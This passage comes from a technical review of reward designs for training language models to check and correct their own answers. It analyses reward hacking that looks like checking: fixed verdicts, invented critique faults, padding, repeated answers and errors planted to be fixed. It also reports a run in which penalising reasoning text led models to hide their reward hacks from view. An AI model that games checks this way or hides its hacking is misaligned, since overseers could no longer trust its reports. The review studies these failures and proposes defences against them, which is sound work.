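| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Rewarding a model for correctly judging its own answers was never clearly better than rewarding only the final answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, step rewards improved the accuracy of these judgments more than final-answer rewards did, but led to slightly lower final accuracy. With both kinds of reward, the model corrected a larger share of its wrong first answers and changed a smaller share of its right ones to wrong ones.

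The format of the responses may explain why outcome reward did so well. A false "correct" ends the response on a wrong answer, and the model loses its reward, so outcome reward already penalises the most damaging kind of bad check. In an ordinary chain of thought, a bad check has no fixed consequence. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding verdicts, because the step version rewards intermediate answers too.

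*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own answers improves its problem solving, and that combining this with ordinary training helps further. The researchers balance the training data, which should make it harder for the model to score well by always giving the more common verdict.

*Q-Reflector* (2026), which trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface, uses unequal payments. A correct "yes" earns 2.5 and a correct "no" earns 2.0, while a false "yes" costs 2.0 and a false "no" costs 2.5. If p is the probability that "yes" is correct, then

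average reward for "yes" = 2.5p − 2.0(1 − p) = 4.5p − 2

average reward for "no" = 2.0(1 − p) − 2.5p = 2 − 4.5p

"Yes" therefore earns a higher expected reward whenever p is above 0.44. The designers wanted this slight bias toward "yes" because a false "no" makes the system stop or try to recover from an error that never happened.

### Better second attempts

Google DeepMind tried to reward self-correction four months before DeepSeek released R1. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024), a model answers a question, is told that its solution might contain an error, and answers again without knowing whether the first answer was right. Before it was trained to self-correct, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

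Simply rewarding the second answer did not teach the model to correct itself. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not, because the model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. The researchers call this behaviour collapse. Their method, SCoRe, tries to prevent it in two stages:

1. Training rewards the second answer, while a strong penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. The model can therefore gain only by revising.
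2. Training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second.

The bonus is

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, repairing an error earns an extra 2 points, spoiling a right answer costs 2, and everything else earns no bonus. (A large bonus could also tempt a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose.)

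In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) tell the model when it has failed. The model then writes a short explanation of what went wrong and tries again with that explanation in its context. If the retry succeeds, GRPO rewards only the explanation's tokens, with the advantage of all other tokens set to zero. They tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown and on function calling, where a model must choose a software tool and fill in its inputs.

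Both papers publish enough figures to show where the gains came from. The table divides the rise in accuracy after the second attempt into three parts, in percentage points:

| Method and task | Total gain | Better first answers | More errors repaired | Fewer right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe, MATH-500 | 23.0 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 14.4 |
| SCoRe, HumanEval (programming) | 7.9 | −1.3 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
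| Reflect, Retry, Reward, Countdown (six models) | 16.0 | 12.3 | 3.8 | – |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward, function calling (four models) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 1.2 | – |

(The last column is empty for *Reflect, Retry, Reward* because its models retry only after a failure. Rounding explains the small mismatch in the Countdown row.)

In mathematics, SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The share of right answers it made wrong fell from 30% to 2%, while the share of wrong answers it repaired rose from about 10% to 14.5%. Repairs accounted for most of the gain only in programming, where the model repaired 12 more of HumanEval's 164 programs, an increase of 7.3 percentage points.

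In an ablation without the bonus, SCoRe's first-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 was still 60.0%, but its second-attempt accuracy was 62.6% instead of 64.4%. The bonus therefore improved revisions and not first answers, though by only nine problems. A version trained on single attempts got 61.8% of its first answers right. The full SCoRe model's second-attempt accuracy was 2.6 points higher, which is a fairer measure of what training for self-correction added than the 23-point gain over the untrained model.

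In experiments by Bensal and colleagues, better first answers account for about three quarters of the gain on Countdown and seven eighths of the gain on function calling, even though first answers were never rewarded. The researchers suggest that learning to reflect improved the models' reasoning in general, but this is doubtful because scores on GSM8K and MATH hardly changed, and some fell by about two points. The models may instead have learned something specific to each task, such as Countdown's rule that every number must appear exactly once. They also got better at correcting failed answers, with the share of Countdown failures fixed by a retry rising from 5.7% to 11.7%.

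The paper compares trained models only with untrained ones. It doesn't include a model trained by ordinary GRPO on the same failures, so we can't tell whether rewarding the reflection works better than rewarding the answer.

Later methods assign a reward to each way the answer can change. Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025) developed one for models that reason about images. It is also called *SRPO*, but was developed independently of the Kwaipilot team's method. *RefTAG* (2026) trains a model to find when sounds occur in a recording, and *M3-AD* (2026) trains one to detect industrial defects.

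| Before → after | SCoRe's bonus | *SRPO* (Wan and colleagues) | *RefTAG* | *M3-AD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong → right | +α | +0.50 | +0.50 | reward |
| right → right | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 | small cost |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | small cost |
| right → wrong | −α | −0.25 | −0.25 | larger penalty |

(*RefTAG* scores answers on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of right or wrong. Its first and last rows apply to any improvement or decline, and the middle rows to drafts whose score does not change. A draft counts as good if it scores above 0.75.)

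The designs differ most in how they treat a check that leaves a right answer unchanged. *SRPO* and *RefTAG* reward it, which encourages models to check even when nothing is wrong, while *M3-AD* penalizes it. Suppose a correction earned 1 point and an unchanged answer lost 0.1. Even if the model never made a right answer wrong, reflecting would raise its expected reward only when the chance of a correction was above about 9%. Kang and colleagues found that usually fewer than 2% of reflections corrected a wrong answer, so a model like those they studied would have to become far more selective about when to reflect. None of these rewards or penalties depends on what the reflection says, so an empty confirmation of a right answer scores the same as a careful one.

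Researchers have also extended the approach to agents, which act over many steps. In *R3L* (2026), a 7B model's retries earned higher rewards than its first attempts 73.9% of the time on household tasks and 36.5% of the time in a simulated shop. These figures don't separate the effect of reflection from the effect of a second try. The researchers also fine-tune the model on verified corrections, because they found that models trained with similar methods lost the skill without this step.

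*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) uses a reward that measures reflection more directly. A model reviews an agent's last batch of tasks and writes new instructions for the agent. The agent then repeats the batch with those instructions, and its average score is the model's reward. If the agent's weights stay fixed, a higher score must come from the instructions or from chance. However, the instructions are meant for future tasks, and the reward covers only past ones.

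### Sound critiques

A model can judge a solution correctly but give poor reasons. In one critique in *Trust, But Verify*, the model correctly rates a geometry solution as wrong and lists four faults, such as an "incorrect ratio", without giving the right value for any of them. RISE gives this critique full reward because its score matches the correct one.

DeepSeek faced the same problem with mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) first trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score the proof. A proof gets 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the score from human experts. The verifier could therefore earn full reward on a bad proof by giving the right score and inventing the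 faults.

To prevent this, experts graded the verifier's critiques, and DeepSeek used their grades to train a second checker, the meta-verifier. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score, and its grade m multiplies the reward:

verifier's reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

The meta-verifier's average grade for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. Critiques can therefore improve separately from scores. But the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, so part of the rise may reflect its biases.

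DeepSeek then trained a prover that writes a proof followed by a critique of it. Without special training, the prover tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward pays for both parts:

prover's reward = format × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m]

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's own score, and m is the grade for the prover's critique. With the format correct, the rewards look like this:

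| Proof | Prover's assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | scores it 1, with a sound critique | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | scores it 0.5 and identifies the real gaps | 0.62 |
| Fundamentally flawed | scores it 0 and identifies the real flaws | 0.24 |
| Fundamentally flawed | scores it 0 but invents the flaws | 0 |
| Fundamentally flawed | scores it 1 | 0 |

The prover gets more reward for admitting that its proof is flawed than for falsely claiming that it is correct, but a good proof gets much more than either. The prover therefore does best by finding and fixing the faults in a draft before submitting a final version.

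Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so DeepSeek was able to label new proofs automatically. The verifier wrote many critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier confirmed or rejected the faults they reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got a score of 1. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

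On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the finished prover could revise its proof up to seven times, stopping when it gave the proof full marks. Average quality rose substantially as the limit on revisions increased. When the prover used its own scores to choose the best of 32 final proofs, the chosen proofs were much better than average. Both results suggest that its self-assessments were informative, although DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs.

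Human experts marked the competition results, which included solving five of six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scoring 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Those runs used far more computation. They started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof, then refined the proofs for up to 16 rounds.

These results don't show how much the 0.24 share of the reward contributed, because DeepSeek did not train a comparison prover on the proof score alone. The prover also started each round from the verifier's weights, so practice at finding faults may have improved its first drafts as well as its critiques.

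### The presence of reflection

The remaining designs encourage a model to reflect without judging how well it does so. In *VL-Rethinker*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) took this approach because ordinary outcome reward had not made their image-reading models reflect. They added a prompt to the end of a fraction of the training responses, telling the model to verify, correct or question its answer, and let it continue. They kept only the continuations that ended in a right answer, at most two per question, and trained the model to imitate them alongside the usual reinforcement learning. This reinforces continuations that only repeat a right answer as well as those that correct an error.

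The 7B model trained with forced rethinking outscored a comparison model given the same training without it by 2.5 points on two tests of visual mathematics, 1.0 on a third, and 0.8 and 0.2 on two broader tests. Training with forced rethinking also worked better than forcing the comparison model to rethink every answer at test time. On MathVision, the training raised accuracy by 8.5% of its starting value, while forcing rethinking at test time raised it by 2.5%. The trained model was not forced to rethink at test time, and how often it did so varied widely between tests.

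These figures cover only final answers, so better first answers could explain the whole gain. Forced rethinking also gave the model more correct answers to imitate. Training another model on the same number of correct responses, produced without the prompt to rethink, would show whether the rethinking itself mattered.

Wan and colleagues' *SRPO* rewards the presence of reflection more directly. In addition to its rewards for changed answers, it gives 0.25 for any reflection inside the correct tags, regardless of its content. It also rewards responses close to a target length, to discourage padding.

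Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, base a reward on the words themselves, but for a narrower purpose. They wanted DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to write less, and found that a reward for short responses could make it stop reflecting altogether and lower its accuracy. They added a second term:

reflection reward = min(0, D / D₀.₂ − 1)

D is the number of times "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but" appear per token, with close repetitions counted once. A fifth of the responses in the training data have a density below D₀.₂. If D₀.₂ is 4 per 1,000 tokens, a response with 2 per 1,000 gets −0.5, while responses with 4 and 40 both get 0. The model therefore loses reward for using these words too rarely but gains nothing by using them more than the minimum.

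Combined with a method that cuts off reasoning after the right answer first appears, this made responses 36% shorter without reducing accuracy. Even without the cutoff, adding the reflection reward to the length reward prevented much of the loss in accuracy. The comparison shows that the minimum is useful when training favours short responses. It doesn't show whether the remaining checks caught more errors, which could be determined by counting how many wrong first answers each version corrected.

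## When does rewarded checking become performative, and what prevents it?

Checking is performative when a model writes text that looks like a check but checks nothing, because training rewards such text. For example, a model can meet a minimum count of words such as "wait" and "check" without checking anything. Every reward for checking allows some performative checking. It is easy to calculate how much a reward allows, but researchers have seen only some of the predicted exploits in actual training runs.

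### Right verdicts without checking

Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems and ends every solution with "checked, correct", so its verdict is right 80% of the time. RISE gives 1 for a true verdict and −0.5 for a false one, so this model averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. An equally accurate model that really checks, catches 60% of its wrong answers and never rejects a right one averages 0.88.

However, a model that is still learning to check does worse than one that always uses the fixed phrase. If it catches 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, its verdicts are right 78% of the time and it earns 0.67. Training would push this model towards the fixed phrase before it learned to check well.

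The problem grows as models improve. When 95% of answers are right, the fixed phrase earns 0.925 and the good checker earns 0.97, so the gain from real checking shrinks from 0.18 to 0.045.

### Planting an error and fixing it

A reward for improvement has a different weakness. Suppose a model answers each question twice and its total reward is

total = r₁ + r₂ + a(r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Being right twice earns 2. Giving a wrong answer first and then fixing it earns 1 + a, so planting an error pays whenever a is above 1. SCoRe uses this bonus with a = 10. A planted and repaired error would then earn 11 points instead of 2, and planting would pay even if the repair succeeded only one time in five (0.2 × 11 = 2.2).

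SCoRe avoids this through the way it assigns credit. Kumar and colleagues add the bonus to the second attempt's reward only, and the first attempt gets credit for nothing but r₁. A planted error therefore costs the first attempt 1 point and gains it nothing. If the first attempt also received a share γ of what the second one earned, its credit would be 1 + γ for being right twice and γ(1 + a) for planting. Planting would then pay when

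a > 1/γ

Kumar and colleagues tried one such version, with γ = 0.8 and a = 1. Because a was below the threshold of 1.25, planting errors still wouldn't have raised the reward, and the model learned to leave its answers unchanged. Their main results show no sign of planting either. First answers improved in mathematics, and in programming the number correct fell from 88 to 86 out of 164, too small a drop to mean much. So planted errors are still only a prediction of what a badly assigned bonus would cause.

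The credit rule also changes the effect of the bonus, because r₁ is already settled when the second attempt begins. The term −a·r₁ therefore can't favour one second answer over another, and on average it drops out of the update. The remaining term, (1 + a)r₂, gives the second answer 11 times its normal weight. A right second answer scores 11 points more than a wrong one whether the first was wrong (11 against 0) or right (1 against −10), so the bonus rewards keeping a right answer as much as correcting a wrong one. This is consistent with SCoRe's gains in mathematics, which came mostly from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

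### Second attempts that change nothing

Kumar and colleagues document a simpler trick, in which the model repeats its first answer. When they rewarded only the second attempt, the share of second answers that differed from the first fell quickly during training.

Fine-tuning without any reward produced an even purer case of performative checking. A model was trained on pairs of attempts in which the second was always right and the first was sometimes right too. On MATH-500, it then got 55.0% of the problems right on both its first and second attempts, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Since 45% of the first answers were wrong, the model wasn't repeating itself simply because there were no errors to find.

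Rewarding the first attempt removes the incentive to plant errors in it, but strengthens the incentive for a model to give its best answer at once and then copy it. SCoRe counters this with its first training stage, which keeps first attempts close to the original model's. Without that stage, second attempts improved on first ones by 2.2 points instead of 4.4. This defence has been tested in training, and its main drawback is the additional stage.

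### Paying for length

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a Llama model with a reward that depended on length as well as correctness. A short right answer earned more than a long one, but a long wrong answer lost less than a short one, to encourage the model to think longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. With enough training, the model padded its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. If a short wrong answer loses 1 point and a very long one loses 0.5, a model that can't solve the problem does half a point better by writing a very long response, whatever it contains.

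The word "alternatively", counted as a sign of trying another approach, became less frequent in this run, so the extra length didn't even look like reflection. A penalty for repeated sequences of words mostly fixed the problem, improving test scores and shortening the responses. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves instead of the whole response.

Other runs produced the opposite pattern. In these, the discount factor for correct answers was lowered, so only tokens close to the final answer got much credit. (With a factor of 0.99 per token, a token 500 places before the end gets less than 1% of the credit.) The model then wrote the reflective word "alternatively" more often, although the word itself was not rewarded. It also gave up quickly on approaches that did not lead straight to an answer, and it scored worse.

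A cruder length reward failed more visibly. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), a small image-reading model received 1 point for a right answer, 1 for the correct format and 0.001 for every token. Its responses grew much longer, but its accuracy stayed about the same. Asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, it wrote that the person was not directly above the giraffe, not directly below it, and kept repeating statements like these until it ran out of tokens. Each statement seems to rule out a possibility, so this is one of the closer examples of performative checking on record.

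Even a thousandth of a point can matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight responses to a question are right, seven have the same length and one is 100 tokens longer. The longer one gets an advantage of √7, or +2.65, the same as if it were the only right answer among the eight. When every response to a question is right, or every response is wrong, only length can make their rewards differ.

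Without the length bonus, the same model took a different shortcut. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, then answered "box" without giving any measurements. Accuracy had risen by roughly 8 to 10 points in such runs, so the model probably judged the distances well enough from the image and wrote the sentence to fill the thinking tags that earned the format point.

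### Paying for the words

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, rewarded reflective words directly. They counted "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" in each response and paid

reward = min(count, 20)/20 + (1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong)

A model could earn the full bonus by writing "wait" twenty times in a row. The formula limits the damage because a wrong response can never earn more than a right one. But when every response to a question is wrong, the rewards differ only by how many such words each response contains, and GRPO would again turn even a small difference in that count into a large advantage.

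Chen and colleagues compared a capped reward for self-reflection words with several other ways of encouraging longer responses, and it was the only one that did not hurt accuracy. They attribute the losses under the other methods to responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Their published curves cover accuracy, length and the share of finished responses, but not how often the words appeared by the end of training or whether the checks caught any more errors. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that the capped reward is harmless and no evidence that it teaches checking.

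Prompting models to use reflective phrases did not help much either. Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 base models with a prompt that described careful reasoning and recommended phrases such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "double check". Compared with a plain prompt, the 7B model scored about the same with fewer tokens, and the 1.5B model scored lower.

### Invented faults

A verdict can also be right for made-up reasons. DeepSeek's proof verifier could earn full reward for a correct verdict even if it invented the faults it cited. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability but don't report how often it happened.

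The grades for the verifier's critiques give a rough idea of how often it invented faults. They averaged 0.85 out of 1 before DeepSeek began to reward sound critiques, so most critiques must have been acceptable. But invented faults are unlikely when a perfect proof gets a perfect score, so critiques of flawed proofs probably lost most of the marks. If half the proofs were flawed and their critiques lost all the marks, those critiques averaged only 0.70. Some of the loss could also come from mistakes rather than invention, since a critique can get a low grade for any fault that is wrong or doesn't justify the score.

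### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has described a related accident that involved a penalty instead of a reward. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and not part of any production model.

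Over the training run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore greatly overstates the decline in open hacking. In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence.

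This case is similar to performative checking but not an example of it, because the training removed honest text, whereas a bad reward for checking would add empty text. The mechanism is much the same, since the score depended on the wording, and the wording changed without any improvement in the underlying behaviour.

### Making empty verdicts worthless

One defence is to pay only for verdicts that beat the base rate. If a share p of the answers is right, the payments could be:

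| Verdict | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1 − p | −p |
| "Wrong" | −(1 − p) | p |

A model that always gives the same verdict now earns exactly zero. In general,

average reward = 2p(1 − p) × (share of wrong answers caught − share of right answers rejected)

Another defence is to keep RISE's scale but have the model judge equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This is what each reward pays when 80% of the model's answers are right before any balancing:

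| Reward | Always "correct" | Catches 30%, rejects 10% | Catches 60%, rejects none |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE's scale | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Base-rate payments | 0 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| RISE's scale, balanced answers | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Base-rate rewards barely widen a good checker's lead over the fixed phrase, from 0.18 to 0.19. They help because a beginner now scores higher than the fixed phrase too, so training can reinforce its checking. Balancing also does this, and it widens both gaps.

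Neither defence works properly if the base rate is an average over all questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 95% of answers right, and half are hard, with 65% right. Using only the question, a model could label every answer to an easy question "correct" and every answer to a hard one "wrong". It would earn 0.15 from the base-rate rewards, most of what the good checker earns, without reading any solutions. Calculating p separately for each question fixes this, as does balancing right and wrong answers to the same question. GRPO already samples a group of answers per question, which provides the data for either fix, but questions that the model always or never solves become useless for training a checker.

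*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* balanced its training data. None of the verdict rewards described in the previous section is adjusted for the base rate, although *Q-Reflector*'s unequal rewards use the same kind of adjustment for a different purpose.

Balancing right and wrong answers in the training set discards data. If 800 of 1,000 answers are right, a balanced set can include only 400 of the 1,000. Balancing can also make a model reject too many correct solutions. Suppose an odd feature is twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones. In balanced training, two-thirds of the solutions with that feature are wrong, so the model learns to reject them. But in ordinary use, with four right answers for every wrong one, two-thirds of such solutions are right.

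### Checking whether the faults are real

DeepSeek's defence against invented faults is a second checker, the meta-verifier, which has been tested in large-scale training. Critique grades rose, and the finished model provides some further evidence that the defence works. On competition problems it failed to solve completely, the model typically identified the genuine faults in its own proofs. A model that had only learned to write plausible criticism would do this much less reliably.

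This defence takes a lot of expert time and computation. Experts first had to grade both proofs and critiques, and the automatic labelling that later replaced them takes many model runs. With eight critiques of a flawed proof and eight assessments of each critique, labelling that proof could take 8 + 64 = 72 runs, whereas a program can check a numerical answer with very little computation. DeepSeek still discarded unclear proofs or sent them to experts. The approach also relies on the meta-verifier being harder to fool than the verifier, though Shao and colleagues checked the automatic labels and found that they agreed well with the experts' judgements.

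### Planting errors to test the checks

A model that always says "checked, correct" will be wrong whenever someone else has planted an error in the solution it is checking. Kou and colleagues planted errors to measure how OLMo-3's markers change in response to mistakes, and a trainer could reward a model for catching such errors. The trainer would have to include unaltered solutions too, or the model could earn full reward by always reporting an error.

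SCoRe includes something close to this. In some runs, Kumar and colleagues had the model revise first attempts sampled earlier from the original model, as well as its own. They report that this can help substantially when training data is limited. The model can't gain reward by introducing errors into text it didn't write, and the extra attempts add little work because the trainers can reuse them.

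A model may learn to correct only the kind of error it was trained on. Kumar and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned models on a fixed set of corrections. As training went on, the models corrected more of the errors in that set's first attempts and fewer of their own.

Their programming results show how misleading the easier test can be:

| Model | Repairs another model's programs | Own first attempt | Own second attempt |
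|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right programs | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% |

The two trained models are almost equally good at repairing another model's faulty programs, but when they revise their own programs, one loses 1.8 points and the other gains 12.2. A model rewarded only for fixing planted errors could therefore score well in training and still make its own programs worse by revising them. To avoid that, a trainer could plant errors the model itself made in other attempts at the same problem, and keep sampling new ones as the model changes.

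### Paying for a check's effect

The most direct defence would be to reward a check only if the answer depends on it. The True-Thinking Score roughly measures this dependence. Zhao and colleagues have used the score to choose text for fine-tuning, which puts much less optimization pressure on it than using it as a reward would, because the model isn't trained to raise the score.

Under a reward, a model could raise the score by moving its calculation into the check. Suppose it writes, "17 × 24 is about 400. Let me check: 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so 408." Altering the numbers in this "check" changes the answer, so the check scores highly, but it tests nothing because it is the first and only calculation. A model that calculated 408 and then confirmed it by division would score lower, since it had the answer before the check. A check that spoils a right answer could also score as highly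 as one that corrects a wrong answer.

The score also requires a lot of compute, with four forced answers per step, or 400 for a response of 100 steps. Letting the model continue to the end is more informative but takes far more compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, as in Bogdan and colleagues' experiment, a response of 100 sentences would need 10,000 continuations.

Combining this idea with planted errors would remove both the misplaced credit and the problem with signs. The trainer supplies a solution that already contains an error, lets the model write a check, and pays

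reward = (share of right answers with the check kept) − (share of right answers with the check removed)

If 70% of continuations end in the right answer with the check and 40% without it, the check gets a reward of 0.30. An empty "Wait, let me verify. Yes, that's correct" gets about zero, or less if it discourages a later correction. The model can't gain by postponing its own calculation until the check, because the first result is already written. On untouched solutions, the same formula penalizes any check that leads the model to abandon a right answer. Scoring every check with 20 continuations that include it and 20 that don't would take 40 continuations per check. A trainer could reduce the computation by scoring only one check per response, chosen at random after the model has finished writing, so that the model can't know which check will count.
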